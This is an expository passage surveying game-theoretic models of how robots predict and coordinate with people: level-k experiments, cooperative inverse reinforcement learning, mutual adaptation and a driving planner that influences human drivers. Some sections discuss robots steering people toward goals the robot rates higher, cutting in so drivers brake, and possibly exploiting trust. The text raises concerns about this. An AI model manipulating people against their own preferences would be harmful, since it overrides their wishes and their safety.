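The model predicts more danger than there is at any real junction, probably because it assumes that the simplest drivers choose at random. If these drivers always kept going instead, a two-step thinker would expect 40 percent of drivers to go, and she would yield. A robot that used the model would therefore need to know what drivers do before they think about each other, and it could learn this only by watching them.

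### Why the same person reasons differently in different games

Goodie, Doshi and Young (2012), in *Levels of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Competitive Games*, suspected that Hedden and Zhang's games had made people look more short-sighted than they are. They ran four experiments with simpler sequential games in which one player's gain was the other's loss. In these games, students tended to assume from the start that the opponent would think ahead. Some kept assuming this against opponents who did not think ahead, and made worse choices as a result.

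Purely competitive games are easier partly because a player who knows her own payoffs also knows her opponent's. The result shows that people can reason beyond their short-sighted default, though drivers may not reason this deeply, because driving is not purely competitive.

A robot could still try to estimate how deeply a particular person reasons and use that to predict what she will do next. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested whether a person's depth of reasoning is stable across games. They had 116 students play four undercutting games and six guessing games, with no feedback between games.

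In the first undercutting game, each player chooses a number from 1 to 7. A player wins ten dollars from the other by choosing exactly one less than the other's number, provided that number is 4 or lower. Choosing 4 also wins against any higher number. Level 1 chooses 4, the best response to a random opponent. Level 2 chooses 3, level 3 chooses 2, and all higher levels choose 1, which is the only equilibrium. In a guessing game, each player tries to get close to a given multiple of the other's guess.

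In the undercutting games, 39 percent of students played at the same level all four times, but only 6 percent kept the same level all six times in the guessing games. A student's level in one family of games did not predict her level in the other any better than chance. Intelligence and memory tests generally did not help predict levels either.

Between 28 and 44 percent of students made the equilibrium choice in the undercutting games, depending on the game. They may not all have computed an equilibrium, because anyone who reasoned four or more steps would choose the same number.

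The students also did not always seem to choose best responses. When the researchers changed a guessing game so that some choices were best whatever the other player did, few students picked them. Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have many rules of thumb and that the situation determines which one they use. Level-k reasoning may be one of these rules. If they are right, a robot that has watched a driver at a junction may learn little about how she will merge.

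They also identified a statistical problem in the many studies that assume players choose best responses with random errors. Errors matter less to a level-1 player, who has no firm expectation about the opponent, so the method can classify even random choices as level 1. This may explain some of the evidence that most people think only one step ahead.

### Reasoning ability and trust

A person who could follow a long chain of reasoning might still doubt that others will do so. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, devised an experiment to separate the two explanations. One of their examples has a first player whose best action is *a* whatever the second player does. The second player has four actions, but only two of them, *b* and *d*, matter for the comparison:

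| Second player's payoff | First player chooses *a* | First player chooses *c* |
|---|---|---|
| From *b* | 16 | 2 |
| From *d* | 14 | 20 |

If the second player is certain that the first is rational, he chooses *b* and expects 16. If he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the first player will choose *c* for some odd reason, *b* is worth 13.2 on average and *d* is worth 15.2, so he should choose *d*. An observer might conclude that he had not thought about the first player, although he chose *d* because of what the first player might do.

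To detect this kind of reasoning, Friedenberg and Kneeland had people play two versions of each game. The second version shuffled the labels on the first player's actions but left the second player's payoffs unchanged. A second player who ignored the first player's motives would have no reason to choose differently between versions, so one who did was probably taking those motives into account, even if his choice was not the best response to a rational first player.

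The experiment extended this to a ring of four players, in which each player's payoffs depended on the previous player's action. Each student played every role in both versions. Of the 267 students whose choices the researchers could classify, 159 (60 percent) reasoned about other players' thinking to a greater depth than they relied on those players' rationality. Limited ability could not fully explain why these students stopped relying on others' rationality.

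About half of the students reasoned about others as deeply as the experiment could detect. Within this group, those who relied less on other players' rationality earned more on average, about £14.61 compared with £13.31. Doubting other players' rationality was often a good strategy because they did make mistakes. Simple errors could also have produced some of these patterns, but differences between two versions of the experiment showed that errors were not the whole explanation.

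The 60 percent figure concerns beliefs about rationality, which are generally different from equilibrium. In these games, a chain of such beliefs leads to only one choice. At the junction it does not, because a rational driver can either go or yield, depending on what she expects the other driver to do. Drivers could therefore all trust each other to be rational and still not know who will go first.

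Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, draw a related theoretical distinction between a player's beliefs about what types of opponent there are and how far the player reasons about rationality. Their aim is to clarify what level-k behaviour can reveal. A driver who brakes for a robot car might have considered only the car's current speed. She might also have worked out that the car should yield, but decided not to risk her safety on it. If she doubts the car, it can earn her trust by behaving predictably. This would do less for a driver who had not considered the car's intentions.

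### How people reach an equilibrium without computing it

Most of these experiments study what people do when they first meet a game, whereas everyday tasks are usually familiar. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) report in their survey, *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, that learning tends strongly to lead to equilibrium if players have enough experience with similar games. In the number game, the average moves close to 0 when the same group plays repeatedly.

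Evidence that people fail to find an equilibrium on their first attempt at an unfamiliar game is a poor guide to how an experienced driver merges, because she has merged thousands of times. It is more relevant to how she would treat a robot car that she has never encountered before.

A person can also play an equilibrium she has learned without understanding it. Suppose drivers at the junction give way to the car on the right. The driver on the right goes and gets 2, instead of the −1 she would get by yielding. The other driver yields and gets 0, instead of the −10 he would get by going. Neither can gain by breaking the rule, so following it is an equilibrium. To play it, a driver only has to look to the right. Most people learned the rule from an instructor, and other drivers soon object when someone breaks it.

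Crawford and colleagues point out that in simple games, people who reason only a step or two often make the equilibrium choices. An equilibrium could therefore predict behavior well even if Sadigh is right about how people think. Crawford and colleagues also give a traffic example of people relying too much on others' rationality. Children have to be taught to look both ways before crossing a one-way street, because they assume nobody would drive down it the wrong way.

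A group's overall behavior can also be close to an equilibrium when its members' individual choices are not. In market-entry experiments, players who cannot communicate decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The number who enter is usually close to the number of places. Daniel Kahneman, who ran early versions of the experiment, wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". Camerer and colleagues explain it with the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players who think further ahead enter when they expect too few others to do so, partly cancelling out the others' mistakes. But too many players still enter small markets and too few enter large ones. Such a result might help to predict how traffic divides between two roads, but it would not let a robot predict what the driver beside it is about to do.

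Conventions have limits too. Crawford and colleagues describe experiments in which two people had to pick the same option without talking. When the payoffs were identical, people often succeeded by choosing the option with the most prominent label. This worked less well when their preferences differed even slightly. Drivers at a junction both want to go first, so a prominent hint may not be enough to coordinate them, whereas a traffic law backed by fines also changes the payoffs.

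The difference between habit and calculation matters when something changes. Suppose a company introduces robot cars that always brake when someone cuts in. A driver who knew this and computed her best response would cut in at the first opportunity. A driver who relied on habit would treat the robot like any other car until a few encounters taught her that it always gives way. Both drivers would end up behaving the same way, but a robot that assumed every driver computes a best response would predict the habitual driver's behavior badly in those first encounters.

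Driving and handing over a mug also allow corrections that most laboratory games do not. In a matrix game, a player makes one choice and cannot change it. A driver can begin to move, see that the other car is not slowing down, and brake. Someone handing over a mug can turn the handle if the other person reaches for the wrong side. People can coordinate in these tasks with little foresight because each person's small movements show what they are about to do.

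Traffic data give some support to equilibrium as a forecast of behaviour. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2021) compares models based on level-k reasoning with models based on Nash equilibrium, allowing for errors in both, using about 44,000 decisions by 4,000 road users recorded at a busy city intersection. In the best-fitting model, drivers choose manoeuvres, such as going or waiting, according to a pure Nash equilibrium with random errors. Each model's fit also depended strongly on the situation.

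This is evidence against assuming that level-k models will predict drivers better just because they did in the laboratory. It does not show that the drivers computed an equilibrium, because learned habits and traffic rules could produce the same decisions. How the drivers reached their decisions may not matter for a robot that only needs a forecast at a familiar intersection.

### Testing self-play partners with people

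Another way to test equilibrium as a guide to human behaviour is to train a partner without human data and see how well people work with it. Carroll, Shah, Dragan and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen, put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on plates. Both cooks receive the same reward for each soup, so they have no conflict of interest.

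In the study, one set of agents learned by self-play, and another learned by playing with a model trained to imitate recorded pairs of people playing together. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the human model they did significantly worse than the agents trained with it. Experiments with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

For example, two cooks who meet in a narrow corridor can pass if both step to their own right or both step to their own left. Both conventions are equilibria, so self-play can settle on either. Suppose it settles on left. The agent then gets past copies of itself every time, but if people step right 70 percent of the time, it gets past them in only 30 percent of encounters. An agent trained on human data would step right and succeed in 70 percent.

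This would not matter in a zero-sum game, but when cooks have to work together, an unexpected move by one can spoil the other's plan.

The experiment did not establish whether the self-play agents failed because people followed a different convention or because they made mistakes the agents had never encountered. It also showed a danger of relying on a human model. When Carroll and colleagues tried a planning algorithm, taking the human into account helped only if the planner had an exact model of its partner, which no robot has for a real person.

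Later work trained agents to work with people without using human data. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. In one example, two players who cannot communicate must choose the same one of ten levers. Nine levers give a reward of 1 if both players choose the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9. Two players who each pick one of the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average reward of about 0.11. If both choose the tenth because it is the only one that stands out, they get 0.9 every time. In the card game Hanabi, where players must coordinate through limited hints, agents trained this way scored higher on average with people than leading self-play agents did, though Hu and colleagues described these results as preliminary.

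Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) also used *Overcooked* in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained a varied group of agents by self-play and kept earlier, less skilled versions of each one. They then trained a new agent to work with the whole group, so it had to cope with different conventions and clumsy play. With real people, the new agent scored higher than both ordinary self-play agents and agents trained with a model of human play, and people preferred working with it.

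The new agent had learned to adjust to what its partner was doing, so it did not need a model of how people reason or an assumption that they follow a particular equilibrium. Adjusting is easier in a kitchen, where a misunderstanding wastes a few seconds, than at a junction, where the car may have to predict the driver's actions correctly the first time.

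## Assuming a shared goal

Roboticists often simplify the game by assuming that a robot and the person it assists want the same thing, like two cooks preparing a meal together. In the game's notation, r_H = r_R, so every outcome has the same value for both players. Neither then has a reason to bluff, and the robot can look for the best joint plan instead of choosing among equilibria that favor different sides. How much this simplifies the problem depends on what else the designer assumes about the person.

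### When only the person knows the goal

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the version closest to Sadigh's game. The person and the robot receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a belief about θ, and the person knows that belief. Both see the physical state and each other's actions. The robot has no private goal, so θ_R disappears from the game.

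The name refers to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot infers a person's rewards from her behavior. The standard method assumes that she acts as if she were alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that she can sometimes do better by teaching the robot. In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

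If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, so a person working alone would make two of them, worth 1.02 in total. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint policy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

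This game, called CIRL, is a Dec-POMDP in which the only private information is θ. This let Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce it to a POMDP using the common-information method. The hidden state consists of the physical state and θ, and the robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ. At each step, the planner chooses an action for the robot and a rule that assigns a human action to every possible θ.

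Planning takes so much computation mainly because there are so many of these rules. With five possible goals and four actions for each player, there are 4^5 = 1,024 rules. Each can be paired with any of the robot's four actions, so the planner has 4,096 options at every step. With ten goals, it has about 4.2 million.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to leave the rules out. A Bellman update is the step in which a planner working backwards computes the value of acting now from the values it has already found for later. By then, the planner knows how the robot would continue after each human action. The person knows θ, so the planner can find her best action for each goal separately:

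V_σ(x, θ) = r(x; θ) + γ max over a_H of Σ P(x′ | x, a_H, a_R) V_σ(a_H)(x′, θ)

Here σ is a plan for the robot, a_R is its first action, and σ(a_H) is the rest of the plan if the person does a_H. The sum runs over the possible next states x′, and γ discounts later rewards. With five goals and four human actions, each pair of state and robot plan requires 20 evaluations instead of a search through 1,024 rules. The planner then chooses only among the robot's four actions.

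Malik and colleagues proved that the result is still optimal. This is because the person and the robot have the same rewards, so the action that is best for the person is also best for the pair.

The update was tested on a cooking game in which the robot does not know which recipe the person wants. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took about 395 seconds and the method with the new update took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved a game with six in about 0.3 seconds.

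Long games remain difficult because the robot's plan still has to cover every sequence of human actions. If each player has four actions, there are 4 possible robot plans for one step, 1,024 for two and about 4.4 trillion for three, before any pruning. Malik and colleagues also built the update into approximate solvers, and the largest game they solved had about ten billion states.

In some solutions, the person teaches the robot in unexpected ways. In one game, a sandwich needs meat and two slices of bread, while soup needs meat, one slice of bread and two portions of tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. If the person wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing, because both meals need bread and preparing it wouldn't show which one she wants. The robot infers that she would have prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup, so it makes bread.

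A real person might wait because she is thinking, or because she expects the robot to act first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming her to follow her part of the joint policy is "clearly infeasible in reality".

### A person who teaches imperfectly

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfect teacher with a noisily rational one. The probability that she takes an action is

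P(a_H | x, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(x, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

where b is the robot's belief about θ, β sets how reliably she chooses well, and Q is the total reward the pair can expect after that action. Q includes the benefit of a better-informed robot, so she tends to choose actions that reveal her goal, without having any separate wish to teach.

The formula is circular because her choice depends on how the robot will interpret it, and that interpretation depends on how she chooses. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, where her way of acting and the robot's way of interpreting her actions are consistent with each other. They avoid an endless hierarchy of beliefs by assuming that she can tell what the robot believes, and they treat her errors about this as part of the noise in her choices.

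In a game with four recipes and β = 5, the computed solution produced the right meal 97 percent of the time. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the person ignores what the robot might learn, did so 46 percent of the time. With β = 1, the person was so unreliable that these rates fell to 29 and 24 percent, respectively. All of these results come from calculations with a model of a person.

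Modeling the person more realistically doesn't make the game easy to solve. Fisac and colleagues note that it still resembles a POMDP and may have several fixed points. For example, suppose a person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The robot could bring the object that matches the button or the one that doesn't, and either code works if both players use it. People would probably match the colors, but the robot can't infer this from the shared reward.

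Malik and colleagues' update also allows for people who don't always choose the best action. The planner replaces the best human action in the formula with an average over the person's possible actions, weighted by their probabilities. It can use any model in which those probabilities depend on how good the actions are.

A further experiment paired robots with simulated people who did not match the robots' models. When the person taught, the pair made the right recipe more than 90 percent of the time, even if she was noisy. When she acted as if she were alone, they succeeded about 70 percent of the time if she was rational and 41 percent if she was noisy. The robot's model of her mattered much less. Averaged over the four kinds of person, the two robots that expected to be taught succeeded 77 percent of the time, and a robot that expected a rational person acting alone succeeded 76 percent.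 Most of the benefit therefore came from the person's teaching, which the robot's designer cannot program.

Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot to see whether people teach. Twelve participants each cooked with two virtual robots, one designed to be taught and one designed only to observe. Success did not differ significantly overall, but with five possible recipes, the pairs did significantly better with the robot designed to be taught. Ten of the twelve participants preferred that robot.

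Many participants said they had behaved the same way with both robots. One said she had chosen ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that some people teach whether or not the robot expects it. But the researchers had told participants which robot expected to be taught, each game lasted only two steps, and most participants had technical backgrounds. Teaching through actions is harder when the task is long and the useful signal comes many steps before the robot needs it.

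### Shortening the list of goals

The robot also needs a list of the person's possible goals. Nikolaidis and colleagues found in pilot studies that people used only a few main strategies, even when a task allowed very many action sequences. They grouped recorded demonstrations into types and learned a reward and a policy for each. The robot then had to infer only a new worker's type, using a POMDP with the type as its hidden variable.

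In an experiment on a hand-finishing task, participants found that the robot anticipated their actions. When the task required complex robot positions, they also finished faster than when they specified the robot's actions manually. But in this model, the person's next action does not depend on the robot's behavior, so the robot can learn about her, but the planner does not represent her as teaching or adapting. A worker who fits none of the model's types may also get a robot that serves someone else's preferences.

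For workers who need individual treatment, Nikolaidis and colleagues borrowed a training technique from human teams. The person and the robot first practice their normal roles in a virtual environment, where the robot learns how the person acts. They then swap roles, and the person demonstrates what she wants the robot to do. This training improved the fluency of the teamwork and people's trust in the robot. It can take many rounds when the task is complex, so it replaces some of the computation with the person's time.

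### One plan for both

A much simpler approach assumes that the robot and the person both already know the goal. The robot computes

(u_R*, u_H*) = argmax R_R(x^0, u_R, u_H)

as if it controlled both bodies. With four actions each, there are 16 pairs of actions per step, compared with 4,096 options in the CIRL example. The robot needs no beliefs and no equilibrium, only an ordinary planner for one agent with more joints or more wheels. Dragan calls this the perfect collaboration model, and found it useful as long as the robot plans again at every step. The person will soon deviate from the joint plan, and the robot can then compute a new one from wherever she has ended up.

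*Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) tested this with an on-screen routing game. A person and a virtual robot had to visit five or six targets as quickly as possible. Either player could complete some targets alone, but others needed both at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait.

The researchers compared three ways of using the joint plan. A fixed robot kept to its original plan unless that became impossible. A reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a target. A predictive robot tried to infer her next target from her movement, made that her first stop in a new joint plan, and assumed she would follow the best route afterwards. For half the participants, the program instead gave the predictive robot the person's next target as soon as she chose it.

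The analysis included 196 of the 234 people recruited online and excluded those who failed attention checks or encountered an error in the experiment. Each participant played 45 rounds.

| Robot | Time saved per round | Change in rating, on a seven-point scale | Both players made for the same one-player target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | | | 18.1% |
| Reactive | 0.52 seconds compared with fixed | +0.72 compared with fixed | 14.6% |
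| Predictive, inferring the target | 0.47 seconds compared with reactive | +0.91 compared with reactive | 8.6% |
| Predictive, told the target | 0.69 seconds compared with reactive | +1.44 compared with reactive | 1.5% |

The inferring robot was wrong about the person's target 27 percent of the time, but people still preferred it to the reactive robot and finished faster with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent replanning limits the harm from wrong predictions. Each new plan also gives the pair the best result still available.

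The study is good evidence for replanning, but it did not test whether people share a robot's goal, because the instructions set the goal and participants earned bonuses for finishing quickly. Participants also chose only where to go, and the program animated the movement. Liu and colleagues add that adaptation may not help where people agree on a schedule beforehand, as in some factories. They cite evidence that workers there prefer the robot to take the lead.

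Replanning also doesn't let the robot predict how the person will respond to a change of plan. If the two start turning a table in opposite directions and each switches to match the other, they will still be turning it in opposite directions. The joint plan cannot represent this because the robot assumes that the person will do her part of it.

### A partner who looks only one step ahead

A robot can keep the shared goal but assume that the person pursues it imperfectly. Dragan describes a handover study in which people took an object from a robot and put it somewhere. The shared goal was the person's comfort, and the robot assumed that she would choose the most comfortable grip at that moment, without considering the next movement:

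u_H^t = argmax r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t).

Suppose that taking a mug by the rim causes a person 1 unit of discomfort now and 6 when she puts it on a shelf, because she has to twist her arm. Taking it by the handle causes 2 units now and 1 later. If she can reach both, she takes the rim because it is more comfortable now, and her total discomfort is 7. If the robot holds the mug by the rim, she has to use the handle, and the total is 3. A robot that modeled her as a perfect collaborator would expect her to choose the handle anyway, so it would have no reason to offer the mug one way rather than the other.

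Short-sightedness also makes her easier to predict. Suppose she has five options at each of ten steps. A planner that checked every sequence of her responses would have to consider almost ten million for each robot plan. If she looks only at the current step, the planner only has to compare five options ten times.

In the study, the robot steered people towards better grips. But the laboratory evidence on how far people look ahead is mixed, and a robot that underestimates someone's foresight may remove options she would have used well. For example, she might hold a mug by the rim because she plans to pass it to someone else.

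The robot also needs to know what is comfortable for the person. In a follow-up paper, *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues explained that their previous work had simply used a cost function that seemed reasonable to them. They worried that it might be wrong even for an average person, and more so for someone with an injury or a disability.

They replaced it with a cost function that the robot learns. The cost grows with the squared distance of each arm joint from a neutral position, and the robot estimates that position and the weight given to each joint. Every handover provides evidence, since the person chooses one grip from those the robot has left available. The robot can offer objects in the way it currently considers most comfortable for the person, or in the way that would let it learn the most.

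In simulations with a two-jointed arm, the second approach learned faster but made people less comfortable during learning. The first failed to find the right joint weights even after many handovers. Bestick and colleagues note that solving a POMDP would give the best balance between learning and comfort, but that it still required too much computation to be practical. So the unknown θ brings back much of the difficulty that the simpler model removed, even when the robot only has to learn how someone likes to hold a mug.

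### A partner with a short memory

The table carriers need a model of how people change their minds. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes one for fast tasks, where people have little time to think. The person starts with a way of doing the task, called a mode, such as turning the table clockwise. She infers the robot's mode from its last k steps. If it differs from hers, she switches to it with probability α, which represents her adaptability.

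The limit on memory keeps the number of histories small. If the robot has two actions and the person remembers three steps, the planner has to distinguish eight histories. With perfect memory, there would be more than a million after 20 steps. The number can still be large when the robot has many actions, because it equals the number of actions raised to the power k, where k is the number of steps the person remembers. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) suggests summarizing the history by a few features in such cases.

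The robot does not know α at first, but it can learn α by disagreeing with its partner. Suppose that adaptable people switch with probability 0.8 at each step and stubborn people with probability 0.1, and that a new partner is equally likely to be either. If the partner keeps her direction after one disagreement, the probability that she is adaptable falls to 18 percent. After two, it is below 5 percent. A robot that wants to turn the table clockwise can therefore try briefly and give way if she insists. Nikolaidis and colleagues call this mutual adaptation. The robot must solve a POMDP to do this, but α is the only hidden variable.

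They compared the mutually adapting robot with one that always adapts to the person. In experiments on table carrying, moving around people, and controlling an assistive arm, mutual adaptation significantly improved team performance, and people trusted the two robots about equally. The arm experiment included a third robot that ignored the person's preference and always went for the goal it rated highest. It performed best by definition, but people trusted it less.

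Both of the simpler robots are special cases of the model. According to *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, a robot that assumes α = 0 and rates both goals equally will help the person with whichever goal she prefers, while one that assumes α = 1 will always pursue the goal it rates higher.

The model leaves out the person's attempts to influence the robot. The modeled person can copy the robot's mode or keep her own, but she does not reason that the robot will give way if she holds out. If a real person learns over several tasks that it does, the robot will classify her as stubborn and let her lead, even when she would have been willing to adapt.

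### Guiding people towards what the robot rates best

The reason for guiding someone may be that the robot has information she lacks. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a case where both players want to clear as many objects from a table as possible. The person doesn't know that the robot cannot see one of the bins and may knock another off the table, or that it cannot lift the farther bottle while it is full of water. The number of objects cleared depends on both players:

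| Robot's action | Person clears cups | She also moves a bin | She also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first, she only clears cups. The robot assumes that after seeing an action go wrong, she has a 90 percent chance of learning the right response to it. If it tries to pick up both bottles in each of three rounds, the expected scores are 0, 3.6 and 3.96, or about 7.6 in total. Always picking up the nearer bottle gives about 6.8, and doing nothing gives 6. The robot therefore does best by deliberately failing in the first round.

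An earlier model assumed that a person who learns anything learns the robot's whole plan. A robot using this model picked up the nearer bottle first and then tried to lift both. When the robot could not observe what people had learned, six of the ten people who worked with it did not empty the bottle in the second round, because they had not yet seen the robot fail to lift it. In an experiment with 60 participants, total rewards were higher with the new model than with the earlier one, by 42 percent when the robot could not observe what people had learned and by 52 percent when it could.

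If the robot cannot tell whether the person has learned what an action does, the computation grows exponentially with the number of robot actions, because each action can be untried, tried with an unknown effect on the person, or understood. Twenty actions give about 3.5 billion combinations. If the robot can tell, for example by asking, it can find the best policy in polynomial time. Nikolaidis and colleagues proved that once the person understands an action, the robot never needs to try one the person doesn't understand. It can repeat the best of the understood actions until the end.

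In this task, the person would agree with the robot if she knew about its motors. It is less clear that the user of the assistive arm would agree. She first steers towards the left bottle, while the robot rates the right one higher, perhaps because it is heavier and should go into the bin first. If she switches to the right bottle, the researchers count this as better performance, but they chose the ratings. She may have wanted the left bottle because it was leaking.

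In their overview, Nikolaidis and colleagues give the robot and the person different rewards when the robot guides people in this way. The two share a task, but the robot maximizes its own reward and treats the person's preference as changeable. In CIRL, her first push on the joystick would instead be evidence about which bottle is better. Even a CIRL robot could mistake her giving in for agreement, unless its model of her included the possibility that she would go along with it against her own wishes. To guide people, a robot needs some of their trust, which it could also exploit.

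### Goals that only partly overlap

In Sadigh's rehabilitation example, even a small difference in goals can affect what the robot learns. Suppose the patient wants to finish early today. If the robot shares her reward exactly, she has no reason to mislead it, and her slow movements are useful evidence that she needs to rest. If its reward counts only her long-term recovery, she can gain by acting more tired than she is. A robot that still assumes she is teaching it will then stop too soon. More computation would not help, because the robot's assumption about why she is moving slowly is wrong.

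The perfect collaboration model can fail more abruptly. Dragan points out that a car shares its passenger's objective, but other drivers have their own destinations to reach. In the earlier junction example, the robot gets its highest payoff, 2, if it goes and the driver yields. A robot that assumes a shared goal will plan to go and treat her yielding as certain. If the designer gives the robot her payoffs instead, it will always yield. If the robot adds the two payoffs together, the total is 2 whichever goes first, so it has no reason to prefer either order.

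Replanning would not reliably prevent a crash. The robot's reward does not penalize the driver's braking, so if she keeps accelerating, each new joint plan can still have her brake a little later and a little harder, until she no longer has room to stop. In the routing game, a wrong prediction only wasted time. To predict that a driver will keep going, the planner has to model her as having her own reward function.

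## Assuming the person responds to the robot's plan

Sadigh and Dragan gave the driver her own reward function but did not have her play the full game. In their model, she treats the robot's plan as fixed and does whatever is best for her given that plan, without trying to change what the robot does. The robot can therefore work out her response to any plan and choose the plan that earns it the highest reward.

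Her response to a robot plan u_R is

u_H*(x^0, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x^0, u_R, u_H)

and the robot chooses

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x^0, u_R, u_H*(x^0, u_R)).

Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. Sadigh and Dragan call it an underactuated system, a term from control engineering for machines with fewer motors than ways of moving. For example, a crane's motor moves the trolley, and the hanging load swings in response. Similarly, the robot controls its own car directly but can move the other car only by influencing that car's driver.

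This removes most of what made the game hard. The robot needs one sequence of controls instead of a policy that covers every history, and it needs no beliefs, because it treats θ_H as known. It also no longer has to choose an equilibrium. In the earlier junction example, a robot that leads goes first because it predicts that the driver will then yield.

Sadigh first supposes that the driver extrapolates the robot's plan from what it has done so far and best-responds to that estimate. She then sets the estimate equal to the robot's actual plan, arguing that the horizon is short enough for the driver to extrapolate well. She accepts that the model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios", but expects it to be useful in everyday tasks.

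### Computing a plan

The method has an offline stage, in which the robot learns what drivers want, and an online stage, in which it plans:

1. Sadigh recorded demonstrations of driving in a simulator, and used inverse reinforcement learning to find the reward weights that best explained them. The robot assumes that every driver has these weights.
2. At each time step, the planner takes a candidate robot plan for the next N steps and computes the driver's best response to it.
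3. It calculates how the robot's reward would change if the plan changed slightly, including the effect of the driver's new response.
4. It improves the plan with L-BFGS, a quasi-Newton method. This uses the slopes at successive plans to estimate how the reward curves, which helps it take steps of a sensible length. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the plan stops improving.
5. The car carries out only the first step of the plan, observes where both cars are, and plans again.

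The third step is the awkward one. A change in the robot's plan affects its reward both directly and through the driver:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

Ordinary differentiation gives everything here except the last factor, the change in the driver's response, because u_H* is the result of an optimization and has no formula. The planner could change each number in the robot's plan slightly and solve the driver's problem again each time. A plan with steering and acceleration at each of five time steps has ten numbers, so every improvement to it would take ten extra optimizations.

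Sadigh uses implicit differentiation instead. At the driver's best response, her reward has zero slope: ∂R_H/∂u_H = 0. If the robot's plan changes slightly, she moves to a new best response, where the slope is zero again. The effect of the robot's change on the slope and the effect of her own movement must therefore cancel out:

(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)(∂u_H*/∂u_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

which gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]^(−1) ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R.

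The second factor on the right measures how much the robot's change alters the slope of her reward, and the inverse converts this into a movement. If her reward has a sharp peak, she moves only a little. With ten numbers in each plan, both matrices are 10 × 10, so the calculation is quick. Sadigh describes the whole planner as close to real time.

The formula requires a smooth reward and assumes no limits on her controls. If she is already braking as hard as she can, it may still predict that she will brake harder. It also misses sudden switches from one path to another. If she is about to pass a slow robot on the left, and a small movement by the robot would make the right side better for her, the derivative only describes how she would adjust her path on the left.

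The planner also ignores the noise in the noisily rational model, which Sadigh uses to learn the reward weights, and assumes the person will give the single most probable response. If four out of five drivers would yield, the car plans as though all of them would.

### What happened with real drivers

Sadigh tested the planner in three situations, first with a simulated driver that matched the model and then with ten people who had held a license for at least two years, using a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the robot's reward was for driving fast and avoiding collisions. The experimental condition added a reward for having a particular effect on the other driver.

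| Situation | Effect added to the robot's reward | What the robot did | What people did, compared with the control condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, cars in separate lanes | The person drives slowly | Merged in front of the person | Drove more slowly (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001) |
| Highway, robot ahead in the same lane | The person moves left, or moves right | Blocked two lanes | Went further left (p < 0.0001) or right (p < 0.001) |
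| Intersection | The person crosses first | Backed up slightly | Crossed first more often (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001) |

People's speeds and positions changed in the direction the robot was aiming for, but did not exactly match the simulated driver's. This is good evidence that the planner can influence people on purpose, at least in a simulator and over a few encounters. However, only ten people took part, and a simulated crash had no real consequences for them.

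In these tests, the designers chose which effects the robot should aim for. Sadigh and colleagues also showed in simulation that similar behavior can result from an ordinary goal such as changing lanes. Their car merged ahead of the human driver, predicting that she would brake, whereas a car that treated her as a moving obstacle merged behind her.

According to Dragan's summary of the user study, the robot earned a higher reward than a baseline that treats the person as an obstacle. But in Sadigh's account, the conditions differ in what the robot is rewarded for. The study therefore does not show that people fit the follower model better than another model in which they also react.

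### One merge worked through

Suppose two cars are heading for the same short stretch of road. The robot tries to take a share u_R of it and the driver a share u_H. Each would like the whole stretch, and both lose out if the shares do not add up to one, because they either crowd each other or leave space unused. Their rewards are

R_R = −(u_R − 1)² − (u_R + u_H − 1)²

R_H = −(u_H − 1)² − (u_R + u_H − 1)².

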